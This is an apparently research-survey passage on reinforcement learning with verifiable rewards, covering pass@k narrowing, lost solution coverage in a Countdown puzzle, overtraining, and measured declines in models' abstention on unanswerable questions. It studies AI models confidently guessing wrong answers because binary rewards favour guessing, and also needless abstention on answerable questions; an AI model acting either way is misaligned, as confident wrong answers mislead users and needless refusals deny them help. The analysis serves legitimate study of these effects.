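The dispute over pass@k began in earnest in April 2025, when Yue and colleagues compared models before and after RLVR on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The mathematics experiments covered Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, on six benchmarks, with k up to 128 or 1,024. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models caught up and overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative science problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine points at k = 128.

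This kind of crossover happens when training makes a model much better at some problems but unable to solve others. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time, and a trained model solves one 90% of the time and the other never. At pass@1, the trained model scores 45% and the base model 5%. But the trained model's pass@k can't exceed 50%, while the base model's does from k = 14.

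The gap also depends on how long training lasts. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems from the Omni-MATH collection and tested it on others from the same source, and on MATH500, an easier benchmark:

| Training step | Omni-MATH pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH pass@256 (%) | MATH500 pass@1 (%) | MATH500 pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
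| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

By step 150 the model had made most of its gain in accuracy and lost less than one point of pass@256 on Omni-MATH. On MATH500, pass@256 had gone up. Most of the loss in pass@256 came later, when accuracy was improving slowly.

They interpret this as sharpening, meaning that training shifts probability towards responses the model already favoured and teaches it no new ones. The sets of solved problems are consistent with this view. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the model it started from solved 19 of those. Lower entropy doesn't fully explain the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's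 sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

Lucky guesses complicate these comparisons. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 uniformly random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one. Language models don't guess uniformly, but a model with more varied wrong answers is more likely to hit the right answer by chance, which favours the base model at large k.

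To check this objection, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved, those with an accuracy below 5%. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they found sound reasoning for 24 of the base model's 25 hardest solved questions and 23 of the trained model's 25. On AIME the counts were five of six and four of six, after they had filtered out problems that seemed easy to guess and set aside one ambiguous case for the base model. Guessing is therefore unlikely to explain the whole crossover, although the AIME sample is tiny. The coding results show the same pattern and are stronger evidence, since a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of unit tests by luck.

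### Counting solutions in an arithmetic puzzle

Pass@k measures only whether at least one of k samples is correct. To measure solution coverage, researchers need a task for which a program can list every valid solution. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines three or four numbers, each exactly once, to reach a target. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, the solutions include 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. The program treats two expressions as the same solution if they differ only in the order or grouping of a sum or product.

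They studied two training runs. For the first, they trained the base model Qwen2.5-3B with PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older relative of GRPO that uses a second network to learn its baseline. The second was a publicly released series of checkpoints from GRPO training of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They drew 320 samples per problem, using 150 held-out problems for the PPO run and 135 for the GRPO run.

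| Run and checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage in 320 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, base model | 0.001 | 0.076 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO, step 50 | 0.051 | 0.500 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO, step 150 | 0.323 | 0.441 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.285 | 0.376 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.121 | 0.633 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.429 | 0.570 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

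Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, pass@1 rose more than fivefold while coverage fell by two-thirds. In the GRPO run, pass@1 more than tripled and coverage fell by 43%. Pass@256 fell by only 35% in the PPO run and 17% in the GRPO run, so it understated the loss of solutions.

Whether coverage rose or fell depends on the starting point. The final PPO policy did better than the base model on every measure, including coverage. Zhou and Li start from step 50 because fewer than 3% of the base model's outputs were in a valid format, which makes its low coverage hard to interpret. The run first widened what the model could produce, mostly by teaching it to answer in the required form, and then narrowed it.

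Coverage fell partly because the model stopped solving some problems altogether. Of the problems solved at step 50, 36% were unsolved at step 275, and drawing 2,048 samples for each recovered none of them. But coverage also fell from 0.564 to 0.286 on the 58 problems that both checkpoints solved, a loss that pass@k can't measure.

Zhou and Li then asked whether the model had forgotten how to carry out the missing solutions or had merely stopped starting them. They grouped solutions by their first number and operation, which they call an entrance. "4 ×" is one entrance, and both of the solutions above go through it. The probability of solving a problem through entrance b is then

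P(solve through b) = P(start with b) × P(finish correctly, given b).

To see which factor had changed, they took 1,530 valid solutions written by the solver and compared their probabilities under early and late PPO checkpoints. Log-probability fell by 4.50 per token up to the first operation and by 0.28 per token after it, so opening tokens became about 90 times less likely on average and later tokens only about a quarter less likely. In the GRPO run, the falls were 8.08 and 0.71.

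They also tested the second factor directly by giving the model the opening. A neutral prompt ended in something like "Let me try: 4 *", and the model had to finish the solution. At step 275, it completed a valid solution from the supplied opening 21.2% of the time, compared with 1.8% when it had to choose its own opening. Picking the remaining steps at random would have succeeded about 7% of the time. In the late GRPO checkpoint, supplying the opening raised the rate from 10.4% to 18.8%.

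Supplying an opening helps any policy with several to choose from, because the policy no longer has to pick that one itself. At step 50, before most of the narrowing, it had already raised the completion rate from 0.9% to 11.3%, a factor similar to the later jump from 1.8% to 21.2%. Comparing the two checkpoints is more informative than either jump. Completion from a supplied opening improved from 11.3% to 21.2% while the model's own choice of openings became narrower. For 28 openings that appeared at step 50 but in none of the 320 samples at step 275, the completion rate was 47.5% at step 50 and 52.9% at step 275, a difference within the margin of error. The model could still complete solutions from these openings about as well as before, even though it no longer produced the openings itself.

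That makes the lost solutions hard to recover by ordinary means. Asking the late policy for a different method raised coverage only from 0.111 to 0.125, and sampling at a higher temperature raised it to 0.127 at a small cost in accuracy. (Mixing in weights from an earlier checkpoint did better.)

Countdown is unusually favourable to this explanation, because only six to ten tokens of calculation remain after the opening. No solver can list all the solutions in ordinary mathematics, so Zhou and Li measured the entropy of the first calculation in each response and the share of responses with a distinct sequence of calculations. They compared Qwen2.5 base models with RLVR-trained versions on six benchmarks. Pass@64 rose only from 0.754 to 0.760 for the 7-billion-parameter model and stayed at 0.774 for the 14-billion-parameter one. The entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% in the smaller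 model and 41% in the larger one. The share of distinct calculation sequences fell from 78% to 44% in the smaller model.

One GSM8K problem shows such a change. A baker intended to make twice as many biscuits as last year, made 15 more than he intended, then dropped 5 and had 110 left. The base model worked backwards from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The RLVR-trained model never did so in 64 attempts, and it set up an equation in x in 53 of them. Both models scored a perfect pass@64 on the problem.

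### Training past the point of benefit

In June 2026, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, offered an explanation for the timing of these losses. They argue that most updates in a standard run can't improve pass@k at large k, because the problems they act on are already solved by that measure. If a problem's success probability is p, a small increase in p raises pass@k at the rate

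k(1 − p)^(k−1).

The rate at which pass@256 rises with the success probability p is large when p is close to zero and quickly becomes negligible as p grows. If one rollout in eight succeeds, the natural estimate of p is 1/8, for which pass@256 differs from 1 by about one part in 10¹⁵. The true p may be lower, since the one success could be luck. Allowing for that, Chen and colleagues estimate the rate at 8.73 when all eight rollouts fail, 0.27 when one succeeds and below 0.01 when two or more do. Training still updates on the problems with successes, and those updates continue to concentrate probability on favoured solutions.

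They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for 20 epochs (passes through the MATH training set), with eight rollouts per problem. The share of problems with at least seven correct rollouts rose from 16% to 64%. Over the last three-quarters of training, from epoch 5 to epoch 20, average pass@1 on two held-out benchmarks rose only slightly, from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The account also bears on whether RLVR teaches a model anything new. Chen and colleagues tracked problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems stopped being solved, so the total fell. A model can therefore gain solutions even as its pass@256 falls. Those solutions may have been in the base model already, since one with a probability of 0.2% would be missing from 256 samples about 60% of the time. So whether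 a solution counts as new depends on how many samples are drawn from the base model.

They also trained separate models on problems that had the same number of successes out of eight rollouts. Training only on problems where all eight rollouts failed raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, whereas training on problems with more successes tended to lower it. GRPO gets no signal from groups in which every rollout fails, so the training on all-failure problems used a reward of −1 for each wrong answer and no group baseline. These updates lowered the probability of the wrong answers that the model had sampled.

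The saturation argument explains why late updates bring so little benefit, but not how they harm performance on other problems. An update that makes a solved training problem easier shouldn't reduce pass@256 on that problem. The reported losses are on held-out problems, so they must come from changes to the weights that all prompts share.

Still, remedies based on this diagnosis work to some degree. Chen and colleagues propose a method that mostly skips problems with successful rollouts and gives less weight to correct responses. Its pass@256 matched or exceeded the base model's on all four of their benchmarks, but it lost some accuracy. On OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad-level problems, its pass@1 was 37.1%, compared with 39.6% for GRPO.

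### How general is the narrowing?

Some results show no narrowing. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model*, ran plain RLVR on five models and tested each on three mathematics benchmarks. Compared with the starting model, pass@256 rose in seven of the 15 cases, fell in six and stayed the same in two. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost 18 points on MATH500, while Qwen3-8B gained 24 on the 2025 AIME. However, some gains are suspiciously large. A Qwen3 model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's long reasoning scored 0% at pass@1 on the 2024 AIME before RLVR, which suggests that the evaluation cut off or misread many answers. Some of the improvement may therefore come from finishing and formatting answers, as in the early steps of the Countdown run.

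Cai and colleagues also tested a curriculum focused on problems at the edge of a model's ability. In each of three rounds, they took up to 256 samples per problem to find that edge, fine-tuned the model on a teacher's solutions to 20 problems near it, and then ran GRPO on suitably difficult problems. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points over the starting models, whereas plain RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. A training pipeline that includes RLVR can therefore extend what a model solves, but reinforcement learning alone may not explain the gain, because the teacher's solutions could have introduced the new methods. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's reasoning raises pass@k at every k they tested.

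*ProRL* (2025), a study of prolonged reinforcement learning, more directly challenges the overtraining account, in which extra epochs cause the damage. Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the range of problems a model solves. The two may conflict less than they appear to, because repeating about 7,500 mathematics problems 20 times is only one way to train for longer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested more diverse training mixtures or larger models.

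The OLMo-3 models, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training, combine higher accuracy with stable diversity. The 7-billion-parameter model first went through supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, and finally RLVR. Zhou and Li measured all three checkpoints on the same six mathematics benchmarks:

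| OLMo-3 7B after | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | First-calculation entropy | Distinct calculation sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.447 | 0.781 | 1.189 | 77% |
| DPO | 0.508 | 0.784 | 1.269 | 79% |
| RLVR | 0.613 | 0.828 | 1.137 | 76% |

The RLVR stage of OLMo-3 added more than ten points of accuracy and four points of pass@64. First-calculation entropy fell by 10%, compared with 30% in the Qwen2.5 model of the same size. The two pipelines differ in their models, data and earlier stages, so the comparison doesn't show why entropy fell less in OLMo-3. It does show that RLVR doesn't have to sacrifice diversity to improve accuracy.

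The fall in token entropy is the most widespread of the three kinds of narrowing and the easiest to prevent. The loss of alternative solutions to problems the model still solves is well documented in Qwen2.5 models, but few researchers have measured it elsewhere. The loss of problems the model could once solve is the least consistent, and varies with the model, the value of k and the length of training. Almost all of this evidence comes from open models with 32 billion parameters or fewer, trained mainly on mathematics and code. Standard RLVR recipes therefore often cause narrowing, especially when training continues after accuracy has levelled off, but optimising a verifiable reward doesn't make it inevitable.

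## What has been measured about abstention after training

To find out whether training removes abstention, researchers can give a model unanswerable questions before and after training and count how often it declines to answer. That count is hard to interpret without a second one, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains needlessly. Take two invented models:

| | Model A | Model B |
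|---|---|---|
| Abstains on unanswerable questions | 80% | 60% |
| Abstains on answerable questions | 40% | 2% |
| Precision (share of abstentions that are right) if half the questions are unanswerable | 67% | 97% |
| Precision if one question in ten is unanswerable | 18% | 77% |

Model A looks better in an experiment with only unanswerable questions, but it would abstain on two in five reasonable questions. Precision also depends on the mix of questions, so a model's abstentions can have high precision on a benchmark with many unanswerable questions even if most of them would be needless in ordinary use.

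### Before and after reinforcement learning

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) compares four models before and after RLVR. Two were base models (Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B) and two were instruction-tuned (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct). The training used PPO with a binary reward on DeepScaleR, a collection of about 40,000 competition mathematics problems. Because only reinforcement learning took place between the two measurements of each model, this is better evidence about RLVR than a comparison of released models.

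The unanswerable questions came from three sets. UMWP supplied 600 word problems, and SelfAware supplied 1,032 factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. The third set, SUM, consists of competition problems that a language model altered, for instance by deleting a necessary condition. People verified the 246 problems in its test set.

In one of the original problems, someone erases a number from a run of consecutive whole numbers starting at 1, and the rest average 35 7/17. The erased number is 7. Without the starting number, the problem has several possible answers. A model trained with ordinary RLVR assumed that there were 18 numbers and answered 37, which is correct under that assumption, but with 35 numbers the answer would be 21.

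Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know." in a box if it didn't know the answer, and only that exact phrase counted as abstaining. After RLVR the models rarely used it:

| Model after RLVR | UMWP | SelfAware | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% | 9% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% | 16% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | 1% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on the UMWP problems fell from 30% before training to 8% after, a loss of about three-quarters. Shi and colleagues report declines for every model on every set, with some rates falling by more than 80%. Most of these declines must be small in absolute terms, because the models' average abstention rates started between 0 and 20%. A fall from 10% to 1%, for example, is a 90% decline but only nine percentage points. The exact sizes are also uncertain, because the paper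 gives Llama's abstention rate as 1% or less in its final results but as 20 to 25% in its description of the training curves.

The instruction about "I don't know" apparently appeared on the training problems too, all of which had answers in these runs. The experiment therefore measures what happens when training offers abstention and never rewards it. With prompts that don't mention abstention, the model would sample it less often, and RLVR might discourage it less. (Most of the models abstained far more when a tenth of the training problems were unanswerable and the phrase earned a reward there.)

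Matching one exact phrase misses other ways of abstaining, such as "the number cannot be determined". It may also understate how often the base models abstained before training, since a model that hasn't learned to box its final answer scores zero even if it abstains in prose. Shi and colleagues also don't report how often the models abstained on answerable problems. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct originally abstained on nearly 30% of those as well, it wasn't distinguishing them from unanswerable ones, and training removed behaviour of little value.

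### Abstention stage by stage

Kirichenko and colleagues tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including some with missing context and some with unclear intent. Another language model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, judged whether each response abstained. It was also instructed to count less direct forms of abstention, such as correcting a false premise or answering each reading of an ambiguous question.

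The judge's labels matched human labels on 88% of a test sample, and it detected 83% of the abstentions that people had identified. The sample contained only responses from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, so these figures may not hold for reasoning models. The judge's prompt also stated whether the question called for abstention, which could have influenced its verdicts in borderline cases.

The headline result, a 24% average drop in abstention among reasoning models, comes from two pairs of models. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B abstained on 46% of the questions that called for it, averaged across datasets, compared with 66% for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the model it came from. The reasoning model s1.1 32B abstained on 43%, compared with 71% for Qwen2.5 32B Instruct. The drops of 20 and 28 points average 24, so the "24%" is in percentage points. In relative terms, abstention fell by about a third.

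Both drops occurred in models trained by supervised fine-tuning, so neither is direct evidence about reinforcement learning. DeepSeek trained its distilled model on text generated by DeepSeek-R1, and s1.1 was trained on reasoning traces. R1 was trained with reinforcement learning, so a model that imitates it could inherit a tendency not to abstain. But fine-tuning only on solved problems could have the same effect without any reinforcement learning. The evaluation may also have contributed, because Kirichenko and colleagues added the words "Final Answer" after the two models' reasoning, which encourages a definite answer.

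Within their benchmark, only the comparison of Tülu 3 checkpoints isolates RLVR. Tülu 3 is a series of models that the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1, with a public checkpoint after each stage of training. The abstention columns give the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained:

| Checkpoint | Abstention, 8B | Accuracy, 8B | Abstention, 70B | Accuracy, 70B |
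|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 base model | 44% | 42% | 49% | 50% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 43% | 65% | 57% | 70% |
| After DPO | 53% | 74% | 67% | 79% |
| After RLVR | 51% | 75% | 66% | 79% |

RLVR lowered abstention by two points in the smaller model and one in the larger. These figures come from only one training run at each size, and repeating the run might change the result by as much. RLVR also had little effect on accuracy, which rose by one point in the smaller model and not at all in the larger. So although the comparison isolates RLVR, it can't show what a longer or more effective RLVR stage would do to abstention.

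Over the whole pipeline, abstention rose by 7 points in the smaller model and 17 in the larger. Some of that gain may come from familiarity, since Tülu's training data includes examples from CoCoNot, which also supplies some of the benchmark's questions. Despite the overall gain, abstention on questions with missing context fell sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such questions.

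Earlier stages of training seem to affect abstention more than RLVR does. Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from the same base model as the smaller Tülu model, using repeated rounds of supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Meta's model abstained on 66% of the relevant questions, 15 percentage points more than the final Tülu model.

Estimates of RLVR's own effect range from a loss of one or two points in Tülu 3 to a loss of 22 points for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UMWP. Differences in design could explain much of this range. Shi and colleagues trained only on mathematics, gave the model the option to abstain but did not reward it for doing so, and counted only one phrase as abstention. Tülu 3's RLVR stage combined mathematics with instruction-following tasks, and the judge accepted many forms of abstention.

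Longer reasoning can also reduce abstention without further training. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised the reasoning limit of s1.1 from 512 to 4,096 tokens, accuracy improved, but abstention fell on UMWP and didn't improve on school-level problems stripped of their context. OpenAI's o1 showed no clear trend. On graduate-level science questions, it abstained 63% of the time at low reasoning effort, 78% at medium and 60% at high.

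The models' reasoning often contained doubts that were missing from the final answer. When the judge read the reasoning as well as the answer, it found more abstentions on unanswerable questions but also more needless ones.

### Prompts and stated penalties

Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a system prompt that described when to abstain and told the model to reply "I don't know" instead of guessing. This prompt raised abstention in ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision. A model that rarely abstains under a plain prompt may therefore still be able to recognise unanswerable questions.

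Differences in scoring make results hard to compare across papers. The judge found that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct abstained on 66% of the relevant questions, but in the experiment by Shi and colleagues, its average abstention rate started at 20% or less, even though the prompts offered the option to abstain. The questions were different, but a judge that counts caveats and corrections will usually find more abstentions than a search for one phrase.

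Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, tested whether models abstain more when the penalty for a wrong answer is larger. They gave 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, the option of answering "I don't know". In the prompts, they described a ternary reward with a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, and asked the model to maximise its expected score. A control prompt offered the option but mentioned no penalty. The questions were 1,319 school-level maths problems from GSM8K, 1,273 medical exam questions from MedQA and 448 graduate-level science questions from GPQA.

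On GSM8K, abstention stayed close to zero at every penalty. On MedQA, no model abstained in about 70,000 responses, although the models got between 6% and 36% of the questions wrong. With a penalty of 100, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only if the chance of being right is above 99%. A model with 6% wrong answers would lose about five points per question on average, while one that always abstained would lose none.

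At low penalties, rare abstention isn't necessarily a mistake. When λ = 1, the abstention threshold is only 50%, and a strong model's chance of being correct may exceed that on most exam questions. Failure to abstain more as the penalty rises is stronger evidence of a mistake. The penalty might have no effect on whether the model answers, or the model might account for it but wrongly estimate its chance of being correct at more than 99%. Abstention counts can't distinguish these explanations, and overconfidence after RLVR could produce the second.

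On GPQA, by contrast, GPT-4o's abstention rose from 4.9% without a stated penalty to 20.8% with a penalty of 100, and DeepSeek-Chat's rose from 1.6% to 10.9%. Accuracy on this test ranged from 24% to 74%, so Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that harder questions make it easier for a model to detect its uncertainty. With a penalty of 100, a single mistake would cancel out 100 correct answers, yet GPT-4o answered nearly four-fifths of the questions.

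Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. Their evidence is consistent with that but doesn't show that the training is the cause, because they didn't test earlier checkpoints of the same models. They found that models tuned for reasoning had no special advantage and were sometimes among the least responsive to penalties. But the ordinary chat models hardly abstained on GSM8K or MedQA either.

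### Production models in late 2026

More recent figures come from the AA-Omniscience benchmark, which the testing company Artificial Analysis maintains. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 short factual questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Every question has an answer, so the benchmark tests whether a model recognises gaps in its own knowledge, not whether it notices an unanswerable question. Models have no search tools and are prompted to answer only if they are confident.

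The main score is

100 × (correct − wrong) / all questions,

which is the average ternary reward with λ = 1, multiplied by 100. Abstentions and partly correct answers count as zero. A second measure, the hallucination rate, is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of responses that were not fully correct. If a model gets 40 questions right and 30 wrong and abstains on 30, its score is 10 and its hallucination rate is 50%.

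At launch in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained on every question would have ranked fourth. GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy but gave a wrong answer to 81% of the questions it didn't get fully right. The benchmark's current version appeared in October 2026. The following table combines results from Jackson and colleagues with those on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard. Values marked ≈ are calculated from the published figures using the two formulas.

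| Model | Version | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partly correct | Hallucination rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | Original | 39% | ≈49% | ≈12% | 81% | ≈−10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | Original | 36% | ≈31% | ≈33% | ≈49% | 4.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | Original | 16% | ≈22% | ≈62% | 26% | ≈−6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | v1.1 | 68% | ≈22% | ≈10% | ≈69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | v1.1 | ≈59% | ≈5% | ≈37% | 11% | 54 |

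Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so scores from the two versions aren't directly comparable. The hallucination rate should be less affected, because its calculation excludes correct answers.

Of the two newest models in the table, Claude Fable 5.1 is more accurate, but it usually gives a wrong answer when it doesn't get a question fully right. Gemini 4 Carbon gets fewer questions right but makes far fewer mistakes. With no penalty for mistakes, Fable would lead by 68 to 59. With a penalty of λ = 4, Carbon would score about 40 and Fable about −20. A ranking by accuracy alone misses this difference. For example, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) places GPT-6.2 Astra second to Claude Fable 5.2 on factual accuracy, but that ranking doesn't show how often either model guesses.

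A low hallucination rate can also be misleading. The lowest rate on an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard was 1%, from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A model that knows very little can still get such a rate by abstaining on almost everything it doesn't know.

Some developers have clearly improved on this measure. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum reasoning effort, with no loss of accuracy. GPT-6 Astra therefore replaced many wrong guesses with abstentions or partly correct answers.

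Google's models seem to have changed even more. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, a news report on the benchmark's original version, gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 13 and an accuracy 14 points above Grok 4's. Grok 4's accuracy was 39%, so these figures imply a hallucination rate of roughly 85% for Gemini 3 Pro. On v1.1, the rate is 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

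These comparisons are between finished models that differ in size, data and every stage of training, so they can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model's overall progress to work on pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, so a pipeline that includes reinforcement learning can produce a model that guesses less than its predecessor. The announcement doesn't identify what reduced the guessing, which could be a penalty for wrong answers, unanswerable training problems or a change outside reinforcement learning.

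## Is abstention lost for the same reason as rare solutions?

Policy gradients can make a rare correct solution rarer still, and some models abstain less after RLVR. One mechanism might explain both losses. The argument for that has three premises:

1. Abstention is improbable on most training prompts.
2. Policy gradients shrink improbable responses even when those responses are correct.
3. Abstention is correct on the questions that call for it.

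If all three hold, RLVR should erode abstention just as it erodes an unusual proof, but the two aren't "correct" in the same sense. A user counts "I don't know" as correct when the model can't answer the question, but a binary checker gives that response no reward, while a rare solution gets full reward.

### Rare on which prompts?

Abstention is improbable on ordinary training problems. Bottman and Oblomkov gave Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct school-level problems from GSM8K with the option of replying "I don't know". Before reinforcement learning, the model took that option on 2% of held-out problems. It was right about 70% of the time when it answered, so most users would want a fairly low abstention rate.

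Models can abstain much more often on questions that call for it. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct abstained on 66% of such questions in the benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues. A model may therefore abstain seldom on its training prompts but often on the questions researchers later use to test it. This weakens the comparison with rare solutions, which are improbable on the same prompts where they earn reward.

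Some of the lack of abstention also predates RLVR. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that a model that fits its training text well will state some falsehoods before any reinforcement learning, even if the text contains no errors. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the text includes examples of people saying "I don't know". RLVR then starts from a model that already guesses, which is consistent with the low starting abstention rates that Shi and colleagues measured.

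### What rarity does by itself

A rare correct solution loses probability when a more common correct solution makes up most of the model's answers to a prompt, but it can gain probability while most of the answers are still wrong.

It helps to treat answering or abstaining as a single binary choice. Let h be the probability of answering and N the number of rollouts in a group. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, if the algorithm doesn't divide by the standard deviation, a group's expected push towards answering is

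(N − 1) × h(1 − h) × (expected reward for answering − expected reward for abstaining).

The direction of the change depends only on the rewards. Rarity affects its speed through h(1 − h), because a group can shift the model towards one choice over the other only if it contains both. In groups of eight, the first two factors multiply to 1.75 when the model abstains half the time and to 0.14 when it abstains 2% of the time, which makes the change about thirteen times slower.

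By contrast, two correct solutions earn the same reward, so their starting probabilities determine which one becomes more likely relative to the other.

### Correct for the user, worth nothing to the checker

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proves that binary grading favours guessing (Observation 1). A binary grader gives 0 to every abstention and 1 to at least one other response. Whatever the test-taker believes, the possible answers' chances of being right must add up to at least 1. There are finitely many possible answers, so at least one has a positive chance of being right, and giving it has a higher expected score than abstaining. For example, a model with no information about someone's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average by naming any date.

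The proof assumes that some answer would receive credit. It doesn't cover questions with a false premise or a missing number if the grader accepts no answer to them, because guessing and abstaining then both score 0. Many of the measured losses of abstention are on such questions, so the observation can't explain them directly.

The argument also concerns benchmarks, which influence training only through the people who use them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their paper, that developers use benchmark scores to choose data, architectures and algorithms, and so end up selecting models that guess. Only one of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave any credit for expressing uncertainty.

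They illustrate the selection effect with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Four models answered each question normally. In a second condition each model answered twice, compared its two answers, and abstained if it judged them inconsistent. The penalized score subtracts one point for each wrong answer:

| Model | Accuracy, normal | Accuracy, with check | Penalized score, normal | Penalized score, with check |
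|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

For all four models, a developer who ranks systems by accuracy would reject the consistency check, while one who subtracts a point for each error would adopt it. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the check no longer lowered accuracy, because the prompt for plain accuracy told the models to make their best guess and the check then picked the better of two answers.

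This experiment involved no training, so it is evidence about developers' choices and provides little evidence about gradients. The connection is more direct in RLVR, because the binary grade is itself the reward. Observation 1 then identifies the response that earns the most reward, but how far training moves the policy towards it depends on the initial policy and the other terms in the objective.

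### What the best policy would keep

One way to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training process is to work out which policy the objective favours, ignoring how training would get there. With the usual KL penalty, the objective is

expected reward − β KL(policy‖reference),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one response to another can't improve the objective. This requires R(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) to have the same value for every response y, which gives

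π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(R(y)/β).

At this optimum, only the reward changes a response's weight, so two responses with the same reward keep their original ratio, however rare one of them is. If a behaviour becomes less likely at the optimum, the cause is its reward, but if it survives there and disappears in practice, the cause is the update rule, the sampling or something else about training.

Take the four-response example again, with the starting policy as the reference and β = 0.1. A reward of 1 multiplies a response's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and a reward of 0 leaves the weight as it was. Dividing by the total gives these probabilities:

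| Response | Start | Optimum, binary reward | Optimum if "I don't know" also earns 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common correct | 0.600 | 0.923 | 0.857 |
| Rare correct | 0.050 | 0.077 | 0.071 |
| "I don't know" | 0.050 | 0.0000035 | 0.071 |
| Wrong | 0.300 | 0.000021 | 0.000019 |

Under the binary reward, the rare correct solution rises to 7.7%, while abstention falls to about 3.5 in a million. The two started out equally likely, so rarity can't account for the difference. Real penalties are often much weaker than this one. Bottman and Oblomkov used β = 0.001, which makes the multiplier e¹⁰⁰⁰. No training run gets close to such an extreme optimum, but training pushes the policy toward it.

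The example assumes that training can teach the model which answer is right. If the model can't work out a fact, it can only choose between guessing and abstaining. When a guess succeeds with probability q, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of guessing by exp(q/β). With β = 0.1 and a starting abstention rate of 5%, the optimal abstention rate is 0.26% when q = 30%, 3.1% when q = 5%, and 4.9% for a random birthday. With β = 0.001, the rate for the birthday falls to 0.34%. Any chance of success favours guessing, as Observation 1 implies, but a tiny chance reduces abstention only slightly when the penalty is strong.

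### Four thought experiments

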